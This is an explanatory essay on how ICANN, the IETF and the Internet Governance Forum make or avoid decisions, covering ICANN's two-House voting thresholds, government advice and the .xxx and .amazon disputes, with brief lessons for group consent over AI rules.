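# How ICANN, the IETF and the Internet Governance Forum Share Decisions Among Groups, and What That Shows for AI Rules

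## What ICANN, the IETF and the IGF do, and what group consent means

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, civil society (charities, campaign groups and other nonprofits) and technical experts take part together. Its longest-running examples come from the internet. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and other unique identifiers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body of engineers that writes most internet protocol standards. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a United Nations forum where people discuss internet policy. The three bodies differ most in whether and how they make decisions. ICANN counts votes by group, the IETF looks for "rough consensus" among individuals, and the IGF makes no decisions.

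### Names, the root and standards

Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, such as 98.37.241.30. A domain name, such as www.ecommerce.gov, is a label that is easier to remember, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses. Both examples come from *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the policy statement in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, called for a body like ICANN.

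Domain names form a hierarchy that runs from right to left. In ecommerce.gov, .gov is the top-level domain and "ecommerce" is a name within it. The root, at the top of the hierarchy, is the authoritative list of top-level domains. In 1998, thirteen root servers held that list; one kept the master copy and the others updated theirs from it daily. A registry keeps the master database for one top-level domain, and companies called registrars sell names in that domain to the public.

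There can be only one public root. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explained that two rival roots could send users of different internet providers to different places when they clicked on the same link. The software that looks names up cannot detect such a conflict and accepts the first set of records it finds. Two authorities could share a domain by agreeing that one assigns every name with an odd number of characters and the other every name with an even number, but they would then be following a single set of rules, so there would still be only one name space.

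The Board called this "a technical requirement, not a policy choice". Uniqueness does require somebody to keep the list, but it doesn't determine who that should be. Whoever keeps the list can decide whether a new ending is created and which company profits from it. The keeper's power is less secure than it seems, because, as the Board pointed out, every full lookup server in effect chooses which root to consult. Nearly all of them choose the same one, because a name that only some people can reach is worth little.

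A protocol standard, such as HTTP for web pages, is a published set of rules for how machines format and exchange data. Two protocols can exist side by side, but their users cannot communicate with each other. Each adopter therefore gains more as others adopt the same protocol, and this network effect creates pressure towards a single standard.

### How the three bodies began and how their output takes effect

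For years the naming system relied on lists that Jon Postel, a computer scientist, began keeping as a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, under contracts with the US military's research agency. At the end of 1992 the US National Science Foundation chose one company, Network Solutions, to register .com, .org and .net names. As commerce moved online, people complained that registration had no competition, trademark disputes were expensive, and nobody accountable to users decided when to add new endings.

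Two attempts at reform failed before ICANN was created. In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 competing registries with up to three new domain endings each, but debate and redrafting did not produce agreement. That September his office and the Internet Society, a nonprofit, set up a committee that proposed seven new endings and an oversight body with seats for specified stakeholder groups. Businesses and others objected that engineers had dominated the work, and by NTIA's account even a revised plan could not overcome the early criticism of the committee's process. The US government then ran its own consultation, which drew more than 430 comments in 1997 and more than 650 on a draft in early 1998. In June 1998 NTIA invited internet stakeholders to form a private nonprofit whose board would "derive legitimacy from the participation of key stakeholders" and on which governments would hold no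 official seats. ICANN was formed later that year and remained under US oversight until October 2016.

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit its policies on names to matters where a uniform answer is reasonably necessary for the openness, interoperability, resilience, security or stability of the DNS. They also bar ICANN from regulating the content of websites. The June 2026 edition still limits the mission by function, according to BTW Media's *Mission limitation after the transition*. ICANN has no authority from any government to regulate. Its policies bind the registries that run generic domain endings, and the registrars that sell names in them, through the contracts these companies sign with ICANN.

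The IETF is older, dating from 1986, and grew out of the group of researchers who had built ARPANET, the internet's military-funded predecessor. It describes itself as having no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and more than 7,000 people take part each year. They do so as individuals, even when an employer pays them. Anyone may write a draft proposal. If it gets through the working group and a wider review, the IETF publishes it in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs).

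IETF standards are voluntary, and they take effect when equipment makers, software developers and network operators choose to build them in. This can work better than compulsion. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with newer ones for AI systems, describes the contest between TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols, and a rival suite that international standards bodies designed through national delegations. The rival faded away despite backing from the European Community and large vendors such as IBM. But TCP/IP already had working code and a growing body of users before the IETF existed, so the episode is weaker evidence for the IETF's procedure than for the practice of building first.

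Voluntary adoption can also be slow. The IETF standardised IPv6, the successor to the internet's main addressing protocol, in 1998, but it serves only about half of internet users today. The encrypted version of HTTP became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites used the unencrypted version by default.

The IGF came out of a dispute over ICANN. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting held in two phases in 2003 and 2005, many governments asked why a California nonprofit was making global policy and why the United States alone supervised it. They compromised in the Tunis Agenda of 2005, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments declared policy authority over public issues on the internet to be "the sovereign right of States", left the existing institutions in place, and asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum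 open to all stakeholders. They gave the forum no oversight function and called it "non-binding", so nobody has to follow the recommendations it may make on emerging issues "where appropriate". The IGF therefore has an effect only if participants act differently afterward in bodies that do make decisions. It has met since 2006, and the UN General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

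### Four rules for deciding

The word "multistakeholder" is applied to all of these arrangements, but it does not specify who makes the decisions. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued in a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024) that the term played no part in founding the IETF or ICANN. The internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, when it needed a vocabulary that the UN would accept. He complains that any organisation can claim the label by inviting many people, while "the real question is: who decides?" His complaint applies to ICANN. Its fact sheet *The Multistakeholder Model* (2024) credits part of the internet's success to a process in which companies, civil society, governments and technical experts "have equal say", but under ICANN's bylaws the private sector leads policymaking and governments advise.

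Four decision rules are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal. Sixty work for companies, 30 for civil society groups and 10 for governments. The proposal gets 48 votes from the company group, 9 from civil society and 7 from government, so 64 people are for it and 36 against.

The proposal passes if the rule is a majority of individuals. Company staff could pass anything they liked without any outside votes, since 51 of their 60 votes would be enough.

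The proposal fails if it needs a majority within each group, because it got 9 votes from civil society and needed 16. Requiring a majority within each group is the plainest form of group-based consent, which means that a rule must win support within several defined groups and not only a majority of everyone together. This is harder to satisfy than a simple majority, because any proposal that wins more than half of each group also wins more than half of the whole, but a proposal can win a majority overall and still fail within a group, as this one did.

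A veto held by one group protects only that group, so the result depends on which group holds it. If a simple majority decides but six officials can block a proposal by voting against it, the proposal passes, because only three officials opposed it. If a majority of the civil society group holds the veto instead, the proposal fails, because 21 of the group's 30 members opposed it.

Consensus depends on objections rather than a count of votes. Strict consensus means that nobody objects, so a single objection blocks a proposal. The IETF uses rough consensus, which requires the group to consider and answer every objection, even if some people still disagree. In a group of 100, a proposal might pass with 36 people still opposed, or one engineer might stop it by finding a flaw that nobody can answer. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who judges whether an objection has been answered.

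| Rule | Fewest people who can pass a proposal | Fewest who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of individuals | 51 | 50 |
| Majority within each group | 53 (31 + 16 + 6) | 5 officials |
| Majority of individuals, with a veto for officials | 51, at least 5 of them officials | 6 officials |
| Strict consensus | 100 | 1 |
| Rough consensus | no fixed number | no fixed number; one unanswered objection is enough |

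The second row shows most of what is attractive and alarming about group consent. Five officials out of 100 people can block what the other 95 want, and each official's vote has six times as much weight in the officials' group as a company employee's vote has in theirs.

How the groups are drawn matters as much as the threshold. If companies and civil society formed one "non-governmental" group and every vote stayed the same, the merged group would favour the proposal by 57 to 33 and the officials would favour it by 7 to 3. The proposal, which had failed under group consent, would then pass. A similar issue arises at ICANN, whose council for generic names sorts its voters into two Houses, one for firms under contract to ICANN and one for everyone else.

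People who think about AI are interested in these institutions because companies now write most of the rules for how their own AI systems behave, and some proposals would make such rules depend on the consent of several groups. Few other institutions have spent decades making rules this way in public. The nearest existing parallel in AI is the governance of the protocols that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, use to reach outside tools. Bucknall and colleagues found that eight companies each appoint a member to the governing board of the foundation that oversees the most widely used of these protocols, that the charter caps this top tier of membership at eight, and that the lowest tiers have no seat. Those rules cover how software connects, however, and have little bearing on what a model should do. Mueller doubts that the parallel holds even in principle, because AI has no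 equivalent of the root zone, a single shared resource that would give rival companies and states a reason to accept one institution. His objection is strong against a global regulator but weaker against group consent inside one company or country, where somebody already has the power to impose the rule.

### Capture, legitimacy and deadlock

Three tests apply to each procedure from here on.

Capture is control of a rule-making process by one interest, so that outcomes serve it over the others. NTIA worried about this before ICANN existed and suggested that "super-majority or even consensus requirements" might guard against it. Such requirements make it harder for a faction to push something through. But they also help a faction that benefits from the existing rules, which can capture the process just by blocking change.

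Legitimacy is the belief, or the justified claim, that a body has the right to make rules for those it affects. People may accept a body whose claim is unjustified or reject one whose claim is justified. Bucknall and colleagues use a three-part division that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf began and Vivien Schmidt completed. Input legitimacy concerns who takes part and whether their views count, throughput legitimacy concerns how openly and accountably the process runs, and output legitimacy concerns whether the results serve the people who live under them. Schmidt argues that a bad process can undermine the other two. The 1996 committee fits her account, since critics who thought it unrepresentative gave its revised plan little consideration.

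Deadlock is a failure to decide because no proposal can win the consent the procedure requires. A decision that takes six years is a delay, which may do just as much harm but has a different cause and remedy. Avoiding deadlock also conflicts with the first test, because moving from a simple majority to a majority within each group, and then to strict consensus, makes it harder for one group to impose its will but easier for a few people to stop everyone else.

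## How ICANN's two-house vote works

Of the three bodies, only ICANN has written group-based consent into a voting rule. The rule governs the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain endings such as .com. A GNSO policy begins with an issue report and goes to an open working group. It must then pass votes of the GNSO Council and ICANN's board of directors before it becomes a contractual duty for the firms that run and sell domain names. Only the Council votes by group. The working group's chair judges how much agreement there is, and the board votes as one body.

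### From issue report to working group

ICANN staff write the issue report, which sets out the problem so that the Council can decide whether to take it up. For example, the Council asked on 16 May 2024 for a report on accented letters in Latin-script domain endings. Staff published a preliminary version on 18 July, received 41 public comments and delivered the final report on 12 September, according to a GNSO Council member's later motion proposing a charter. This step took nearly four months, and policy negotiations had not yet begun.

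The charter sets the questions the working group must answer. After the Council approves the charter, a call for volunteers goes out, and the GNSO's guidelines let almost anyone respond. The secretariat checks that each applicant is a real person and asks for a statement of interest, which it publishes. Members normally elect their own chair, subject to the Council's approval.

After the discussion has run its course, the chair gives each proposed recommendation one of these grades:

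- Full consensus: nobody speaks against the recommendation at its last reading.
- Consensus: most agree and only a small minority disagrees.
- Strong support but significant opposition: most of the group is in favour, but a significant number of people are not.
- Divergence: no position has strong support.
- Minority view: a small number of people support a proposal, often in answer to one of the grades above.

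The guidelines attach no numbers to "small minority" or "significant", so the grade depends heavily on the chair's judgment. The chair publishes an estimate, the group debates it, and the chair revises it until the group accepts the result. A chair may take a poll if a deadline is close or if several rounds have not settled the grade, but the guidelines warn against letting polls turn into votes, because members of a divided group often dispute what the questions meant. Members who think the chair has misjudged can appeal to the Council's liaison and then to the Council's chair. The Council must attach a statement of any appeal to the working group's report.

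Judging agreement makes more sense than counting votes in a group that anyone can join, because a company could win a vote by enrolling its staff. Some danger remains, since forty people who repeat one argument may still look like strong support. The guidelines' main safeguard is to instruct the chair to inform the Council of any "over-representation to the point of capture".

The working group publishes an initial report, takes public comments and sends a final report to the Council. In the final report it may use only the word "Consensus", not near-synonyms such as "rough consensus", because the word may have legal implications. Registries' and registrars' contracts commit them to follow policies that rest on consensus, so an imprecise term could give one of them grounds to dispute a policy.

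### The Council's seats and thresholds

Article 11 of ICANN's bylaws gives the Council 21 members, 20 of whom vote. The registries and the registrars choose three each. The Commercial Stakeholder Group, made up of businesses, intellectual property owners and internet providers, chooses six, as does the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group. The Nominating Committee, which fills some ICANN posts with people no stakeholder group has chosen, appoints the last three, one of whom has no vote.

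The voting members sit in two Houses. The Contracted Parties House has seven votes, with three held by registries, three by registrars and one by a Nominating Committee appointee. The Non-Contracted Parties House has thirteen, with six held by commercial members, six by noncommercial members and one by an appointee. Other ICANN bodies may send liaisons, who can speak but not vote. No company may have more than one officer, director or employee on the Council at a time, and members normally serve at most two consecutive two-year terms.

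These numbers have held for a long time, and draft bylaws from ICANN (2009) contain the same allocation of seats. The amendments the Board approved in May 2026 did not change Article 11. ICANN (2026) proposed changes to Articles 17 and 18, which cover oversight of the root zone's operation, and ICANN gave notice of a further change, to Article 27. The GNSO's *Final Proposed Agenda 2026-06-07* (2026) still applied a simple majority of each House and cited Article 11 as the authority.

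A motion needs a majority of each House unless Article 11 sets another threshold. Starting work is easier. A request for an issue report needs more than a quarter of each House or a majority of one, and starting a policy process within ICANN's scope needs more than a third of each House or more than two thirds of one. The hardest threshold is the "GNSO supermajority", which takes two thirds of each House, or three quarters of one House and a majority of the other. The GNSO publishes a table that converts most of these fractions into vote counts. The counts below agree with that table and add the two-thirds route, which it omits.

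| Motion | Votes needed across both Houses | Or votes in one House alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request an issue report | 2 of 7 and 4 of 13 | 4 of 7, or 7 of 13 |
| Start a policy process within scope, or approve its charter | 3 of 7 and 5 of 13 | 5 of 7, or 9 of 13 |
| Pass an ordinary motion | 4 of 7 and 7 of 13 | not possible |
| Reach a supermajority | 5 of 7 and 9 of 13, or 6 of 7 and 7 of 13, or 4 of 7 and 10 of 13 | not possible |

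Nine members of the Non-Contracted House can therefore start a policy process that every registry and registrar opposes. Ending one early is much harder, because before the final report the Council can terminate a process only for significant cause and by a supermajority. The power of registries and registrars comes at the end, when the Council votes on the result.

### Who can block what

Any four members of the Contracted House, a fifth of the Council's twenty votes, can stop an ordinary motion, because only three possible yes votes remain in that House. Registries and registrars hold six of its seven seats, so together they can stop every motion that needs both Houses, with two votes to spare. If the same twenty people voted in a single chamber, a majority would be eleven, and the thirteen members from the other House could pass a rule without any votes from the Contracted House.

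The noncommercial group is in a weaker position. If all six of its members oppose an ordinary motion, the six commercial members and the Nominating Committee's appointee still make a majority of seven out of thirteen. The commercial members can be outvoted the same way, so when the two groups vote as blocs against each other, the appointee decides the House's vote.

A policy recommendation without a supermajority also needs at least one supporter from each of at least three of the four stakeholder groups. For example, if every registrar and noncommercial member votes no and everyone else votes yes, the recommendation has a majority in both Houses. The three registries and their House's appointee cast four votes, and the commercial members and the other appointee cast seven. The recommendation still fails because only two stakeholder groups support it.

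A motion can win a supermajority even if all six noncommercial members oppose it, but only by one route. Their House can then cast at most seven yes votes, and two of the three routes require nine or ten. The third route requires six of the seven votes in the Contracted House and a bare majority in the noncommercial members' House, so every commercial member and the appointee in that House must vote yes.

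There is no such way around the Contracted House. Even if all thirteen members of the other House agree, a supermajority needs four votes from the Contracted House. The appointee can supply only one, so at least three must come from members whom the registries or registrars chose. But those members need not come from the firms that will bear the cost. The three registrars and the appointee, with ten votes from the other House, could impose a duty on registries that all three registry members opposed.

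Smaller groups of opponents can also defeat a supermajority by combining across the two houses. Three members of the Contracted House and four of the other are enough, as are two from the Contracted House and five from the other, although in each case the opponents in either house could not do it alone.

### Why a missing vote counts against a motion

Each threshold is a share of a house's seats. The operating procedures that the GNSO (2026) drafted in September set the number of seats counted at 7 for the Contracted House and 13 for the other house, whoever attends. Suppose that two members of the Contracted House are ill, one abstains, one votes no and three vote yes. The motion fails even though more members voted yes than no, because three is less than half of seven, and the abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

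This prevents a faction from passing a rule on a day when its opponents are away. It also means that carelessness helps whoever wants no change, so the procedures include remedies. A stakeholder group can instruct an abstaining member to vote yes or no, and the member must obey. A member can give the vote to a colleague as a proxy, or the group can name a temporary substitute. For certain important votes, including those to approve a policy recommendation, absent members can also vote after the meeting, normally within 72 hours.

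The quorum rule gives each stakeholder group another way to block votes. The Council cannot vote unless a majority of each House is present, including at least one member of each stakeholder group. The six noncommercial members cannot stop an ordinary motion by voting no, but if all six stay away, the Council cannot vote at all. The registries can do the same with only three absences. Substitutes do not solve this, because the absent members' own group decides whether to send any. A group that stays away blocks every vote at that meeting, including those it wanted to win.

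The two voting appointees are the only members no group can instruct, so their independence matters whenever a House splits evenly. Article 11 lets three quarters of a House remove its appointee for cause, although the Board can reverse the removal on appeal. Removal takes six votes in the Contracted House, the number the registries and registrars hold together. It takes ten in the other House, so neither the commercial nor the noncommercial group could remove the appointee without help from the other.

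### The Board's vote and the contract

The Council's recommendation goes next to the Board. For a policy that would substantially affect third parties, the Board must give at least 21 days' notice and take comments. If the policy also raises public policy concerns, the Board must ask for the opinion of the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN. Afterwards, the Board must publish its reasons and each director's vote.

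The Board has sixteen voting directors. The Nominating Committee chooses eight of them. The body for internet addresses, the body for country-code endings such as .uk, and the GNSO choose two each, and the At-Large community, which represents individual users, chooses one. The chief executive holds the sixteenth seat. Four liaisons, from the governments' committee, two technical advisory committees and the IETF, attend without a vote. Each GNSO House fills one of the GNSO's two seats by a 60 percent vote of its members. The registries and registrars therefore dominate one House but directly control the choice of only one of the sixteen directors.

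Annex A of the bylaws limits the Board's power to reject a GNSO recommendation. If a GNSO supermajority supported the recommendation, the Board must adopt it unless more than two thirds of the Board votes that the policy is not in the best interests of the ICANN community or of ICANN. With all sixteen directors present, rejection takes eleven votes, so six directors can prevent rejection by withholding their votes. If the recommendation passed without a supermajority, a simple majority of the Board can reject it.

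The figure of eleven can fall when directors are absent. Under a general clause in the bylaws, only directors present at a vote count, unless the rule being applied refers to "all Directors". Another clause requires a majority of all directors, which is nine, for any action on policies that substantially affect third parties. Together, these clauses suggest that nine directors could reject a supermajority recommendation at a meeting of thirteen or fewer.

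If the Board refuses a recommendation, it explains its reasons to the GNSO Council. The Council then affirms or modifies the recommendation and returns it as a "Supplemental Recommendation", to which the same voting rules apply. In September and October 2023, the Board refused some recommendations about new domain endings, and in April 2024 the Council convened a small team to draft its reply. Because the Board does not write a replacement for a recommendation it refuses, the two bodies can pass the same question back and forth if neither gives way.

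An adopted recommendation becomes a consensus policy, which binds registries and registrars even if they signed their contracts before ICANN adopted it. Two annexes to the bylaws list the subjects on which such policies may bind them. ICANN's staff then turn the policy into detailed requirements, following the procedure in ICANN's *Consensus Policy Implementation Framework* (2019), and report their progress to the Council and the Implementation Review Team. A firm that ignores the policy breaches its contract and can ultimately lose it.

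The supermajority also matters because some of the contracts treat "a two-thirds vote of the council" as proof that a consensus exists. Where a contract contains those words, Article 11 requires a GNSO supermajority for any recommendation that imposes new obligations. A bare majority of both Houses can put a recommendation before the Board but cannot create a new duty under such a contract.

### How the Council came to have two Houses

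The phrase about two thirds of "the council" suits a single chamber, and the GNSO Council was a single chamber until the restructuring of 2008 and 2009. Under the older rules, which a bylaw amendment from ICANN (2008) reproduces in part, a majority of the members present could pass a motion. A separate clause gave registry and registrar members two votes each and everyone else one.

Weighted voting made the two sides equal. The six contracted members had two votes each, for a total of 12. The four other constituencies, for business, intellectual property, internet providers and noncommercial users, had three members each with one vote per member, so they also had 12. Three Nominating Committee appointees brought the total to 27. With everyone present, an ordinary motion needed 14 votes, so the four constituencies could pass one with the support of two appointees even if all the contracted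 firms opposed it. A two-thirds vote needed 18, and everyone outside the contracted firms had only 15 votes combined. The firms could therefore already block a policy that required two thirds on their own, but only if five of their six members refused to support it.

The Board had opened a review of the GNSO in 2005 and hired the London School of Economics to carry it out in February 2006. ICANN's *Voting Thresholds for Council Decisions* lists the resolutions that followed. After two years of reports and comments, the Board created a working group on the Council's structure on 26 June 2008. The group reported on 25 July, and on 1 October the Board adopted every voting threshold it had proposed. That December the Board asked GNSO and At-Large members to propose jointly how the noncommercial group should be made up, and in May 2009 it postponed work on the stakeholder groups' charters by another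 month.

ICANN redistributed power when it replaced the double votes with two Houses in which each member has one vote. Contracted firms gained the power to block ordinary motions, and four members of their House became enough to stop a supermajority. The noncommercial side went from three seats to six, while the three commercial constituencies went from nine to six. These two groups now share a House, where the noncommercial side has enough votes to oppose the commercial constituencies.

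That loss probably helps explain a later protest. In 2016 a GNSO drafting team considered how the organization should use some new powers that the community had gained over the Board. According to the team's report (GNSO, 2016), the members from the business, intellectual property and internet provider constituencies did not support letting the Council exercise any of those powers by voting in its "present House-bound structure". The team graded its recommendation as "Strong support but significant opposition", the third of the five grades that working groups use. The Council nevertheless votes by House on those powers today.

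### The case for the firms' block, and the case against

The argument for giving registries and registrars their own House starts from their contracts, which commit them to rules that nobody has yet written. Being able to block new rules makes signing less risky. The firms also know what a rule would cost to implement and whether their systems could carry it out. Because there are few of them, people who bear none of the cost could outvote them every time without some protection. ICANN's commitments include ensuring that "those entities most affected can assist in the policy development process".

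Assisting with a policy is a weaker power than blocking it, however, and policies affect more people than the firms, including those who register names and victims of fraud that uses them. Customers and nonprofits must share the other House, and individual users are represented only by a committee that gives advice. Commercial and noncommercial members often want opposite things, for instance when stronger trademark protection would restrict what other people can register. Registries and registrars also have disputes, since registries sell through registrars, but they share an interest in avoiding new duties. A House whose members usually agree can block a policy more easily than a divided one.

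The block also makes it easy for a group to capture the process through obstruction, because four withheld votes keep the existing rules in place. The bylaws list "avoiding capture" among ICANN's core values, yet the Council's procedures accept self-interested voting. The GNSO's 2026 draft states that Council members have no fiduciary duty to act in ICANN's best interests, and that voting for a measure that benefits them financially is not a conflict of interest. Members must disclose such interests but need not abstain. This is consistent with a system in which members represent groups. The only check on a self-interested majority in one House is therefore the other House, which can block a bad rule but cannot pass a good one on its own.

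The main dispute is over how far the contract argument reaches. It supports letting the firms block rules that impose duties on them, since they must carry those rules out. It gives much less support to the default threshold, under which the same four votes can stop motions that impose no duties on them. The older Council came closer to limiting the block to rules that bind the firms, because they could block a policy that needed two-thirds on their own but could lose an ordinary vote. Anyone designing a similar vote on AI rules would face the same choice, because AI developers would also have to carry out whatever the groups agreed. A House of their own would let them block everything, while a special threshold for rules that bind them would give them a say over only those rules.

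## How governments are heard at ICANN

Governments have no votes on the GNSO Council or the Board. They speak through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), whose advice can slow a Board decision and make it harder but cannot block it.

### Advice without a vote

In 1998 the US government wanted a private body on which governments held no official seats, and ICANN's bylaws still follow that plan. They bar officials of national governments, and of organisations that governments set up by treaty, from serving as directors. They define an official as someone who holds elected office or whose main job in government is to develop or influence public policy. The same definition applies to the representatives whom governments send to the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), so anyone who qualifies for the committee is barred from the Board.

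Any national government may join the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The committee elects its own chair, writes its own rules and may raise any matter directly with the Board. Its liaison can speak at Board meetings and read the directors' papers. The Board can dismiss other liaisons by a three-quarters vote, but it can only ask the GAC to consider replacing the GAC's liaison.

The Board must give every advisory committee a reasoned reply, but only the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) can give advice that takes extra votes to reject and obliges the Board to negotiate afterwards. In return, governments accept private leadership of the process.

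### What the Board must do with consensus advice

The committee usually ends a meeting with a communiqué, which may mix formal advice with comments and updates. Only advice that the committee labels "GAC Consensus Advice" gets the full protection. The GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025) follow United Nations practice in defining consensus as general agreement without any formal objection, so a single formal objection blocks consensus and silence counts as consent.

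Members who miss a meeting have no say in its decisions, because the principles don't allow proxies and treat decisions as valid without the absent members. A quorum is one third of the members. According to CADE's *ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee publishes Mumbai communiqué after ICANN85 meeting* (2026), 70 member governments took part in the March 2026 meeting. Those 70 could have issued consensus advice on behalf of the whole committee, but an objection from any one of them would have blocked it. When a member objects, the chair passes the full range of views to the Board.

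The Board must seriously consider all GAC advice but does not have to follow it. If it decides to act against any of that advice, it must tell the committee and give reasons. Rejecting consensus advice also takes at least 60 percent of the Board, and the two sides must then try, in good faith and without undue delay, to find a "mutually acceptable solution". If they fail, the Board may go ahead, but its final decision must explain why it did not follow the advice. Governments whose advice is rejected keep their rights and duties over public policy at home.

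The 60 percent figure remained in the bylaws after the 2026 amendments. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* cites it from the version amended on 3 July.

The 60 percent threshold for rejecting governments' consensus advice is only slightly higher than an ordinary majority. If all sixteen directors attend, an ordinary majority is nine votes and 60 percent is ten. Rejecting a recommendation that a GNSO supermajority supported takes eleven, so by this measure the Council's supermajority gets slightly more protection than a consensus of governments. At lower attendance, the gap between an ordinary majority and 60 percent is never more than one vote. The 60 percent is a share of the directors present, so an abstention helps the governments as much as a vote on their side.

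### Why one objection removes the protection

Until 2016, the Board had to seek a mutually acceptable solution whenever it went against GAC advice of any kind, but the bylaws set no special threshold for rejecting it. That arrangement depended on the GAC's habit of working by consensus. As the United States prepared to give up its oversight, a working group drawn from across ICANN ran what it called stress tests, checking the organization's rules against imagined failures.

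ICANN's *Annex 11* describes Stress Test 18, in which the GAC changes its own rules and starts adopting advice by majority vote. A bloc of governments could then have forced the Board to negotiate over advice that other governments opposed. The GAC could change its rules without outside approval, and it still can. Under its principles, a simple majority of the members present can open the rules to revision, and a simple majority can adopt the change after at least 60 days of consultation.

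The working group left the GAC free to set its own rules and changed the Board's duties instead. Since 2016, the Board has needed a 60 percent vote to reject GAC advice, and has had to negotiate with the committee, only when no government formally opposed the advice. If the GAC switched to majority voting, the Board would still have to consider majority advice and explain any departure from it, but it could reject that advice by an ordinary vote and would have no duty to negotiate.

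Governments had already given some assurances in the GAC's 2015 Dublin communiqué. According to ICANN's papers, the principles the working group drew from it included a commitment to consensus and a promise not to adopt advice by simple majority. The governments also accepted that the Board could disagree with them after trying to find a solution.

The size of the threshold was negotiated. The idea of a higher one goes back at least to April 2011, when CircleID's *Bringing a Responsible Closure to the gTLD Implement Process* (2011) proposed that consensus advice should stand unless more than 66 percent of the Board voted against it. One ICANN working draft required two thirds, and it kept the duty to negotiate even where a "very small minority" of governments had objected. The final text set the threshold at 60 percent and dropped the exception for small minorities. With a full Board, rejecting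 advice takes ten votes rather than the eleven that two thirds would require. Losing the exception probably hurt governments more, because a single dissenter can now remove the protection from advice that every other member supports.

People outside government objected to raising the threshold. The NCSG, the Council's noncommercial group, called one such proposal "a terrible idea" and argued that it would move power from ICANN's open policy process to a less transparent and less accountable body. The 2016 settlement partly addressed this concern. The GAC has a seat in the Empowered Community, whose members can reject some Board decisions, but its vote does not count in challenges to decisions based on its own consensus advice.

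A narrower dispute was about timing. In papers published by ICANN, a commenter warned that the new wording would prevent the Board from opening talks with governments early, since the old text let it do so before a formal vote. The working group replied that the old wording had never really allowed this, because under California law a board can decide things only by voting. The warning seems to have been too pessimistic. The Board opened talks in June 2024, after finding that a planned action "was or might be" inconsistent with GAC advice, and did not reject the advice until January 2025.

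### .xxx and .amazon

BTW Media traces two disputes over domain endings that show how much influence government advice can have. In the first, ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, an ending for pornographic sites. ICANN refused in 2007, and ICM went to independent review, in which an outside panel examines whether ICANN has followed its own rules. The panel found that the Board had been inconsistent in reconsidering its earlier conclusion that the application met the criteria. In June 2010 the Board accepted parts of that finding and returned to the proposed contract.

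Many governments still disliked .xxx. In December 2010 the Board concluded that signing the contract would conflict with three items of GAC advice, so it started the formal consultation. Directors sent the GAC a detailed position, met with it in Brussels and continued the talks in San Francisco. On 16 March 2011 the GAC reported that some members neither endorsed nor opposed .xxx, while others were "emphatically opposed" and warned that governments might block access to it. Two days later the Board declared that the talks had failed, published its reasons and approved the contract by nine votes to three, with four abstentions.

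The advice added about three months to the process and forced the Board to defend its decision in public, but it did not stop the name. The earlier years of delay had other causes, including ICANN's own handling of the application.

The same vote might fail today, because nine of sixteen directors is 56 percent, one vote short of what the Board now needs to reject consensus advice. The comparison is rough. The directors who abstained had less reason to take a side when nine votes were enough, and it is unclear whether all three items of advice would have met the 2016 definition of consensus.

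In the second dispute, the retailer Amazon applied for .amazon. The eight member states of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, which share the rainforest region, objected to a company holding the name. The GAC advised the Board not to let the applications proceed, and in 2014 the Board accepted that advice.

Amazon also went to independent review. The panel left the decision on the name to the Board, recommending that it promptly reconsider the applications and judge for itself whether well-founded public policy reasons justified refusing them. The bylaws likewise require directors to act on their own view of ICANN's best interests and not as anybody's representatives. In October 2017 the Board asked the GAC for more information about the merits. The Board then spent more than a year looking for a solution that governments, the treaty organization and Amazon could all accept. On 15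 May 2019 it found Amazon's proposed commitments acceptable and ordered staff to continue processing the applications, although some governments were still concerned.

The advice had a much larger effect in this case. It stopped the applications in 2014, delayed a favourable decision by five years, and meant Amazon had to offer commitments before it could proceed. But the eight countries did not get the refusal they had asked for, or any right to withhold consent. The case also limited the Board's freedom to agree with governments, because a decision is open to review if a director accepts advice without examining the reasons for it.

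### Too little power or too much

Critics who think governments have too little power can point out that registries and registrars can block a rule that would cost them money, while governments, which are responsible for public policy, can only ask the Board to reconsider. The GAC may recommend a new policy on generic names, but the GNSO has to develop it. A government that fails to persuade a working group may therefore repeat its objection to the Board, and companies and nonprofits that have spent years on a compromise then see this as an attempt to reopen a settled question.

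However, governments also have power outside ICANN. They can pass laws that bind registries and registrars in their territory, and the governments that opposed .xxx warned that access to it might be blocked. A formal vote at ICANN would add to that power, and officials could use it to override everyone else. This argument is more convincing for large countries than for small ones. A company may change its practices worldwide to keep a large market, but it can ignore a small one, and small governments also have fewer staff to follow ICANN's work. Advice may be their main way to influence a foreign registry, and the GAC gives each of them the same power to object as the largest state.

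The opposite criticism is that governments' advice already works as a veto. When every director is present, seven can block the rejection of consensus advice. Directors may also want to avoid months of talks and a public quarrel with governments that could regulate the industry. These pressures can matter even without a vote, because staff can drop or soften a proposal before it reaches the Board.

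The Board's handling of auctions for new domain endings is the clearest recent evidence of how governments are heard under the 60 percent rule. ICANN can hold an auction as a last resort when several applicants want the same ending and cannot agree. In June 2023 the GAC advised the Board to avoid such auctions between commercial and noncommercial applicants, and suggested drawing lots as one alternative. On 8 June 2024 the Board opened the consultation that ICANN's procedures require. It explained that sorting applicants by business plan would be difficult, that a lottery might be unlawful, and that it had already adopted policy recommendations that kept the auctions.

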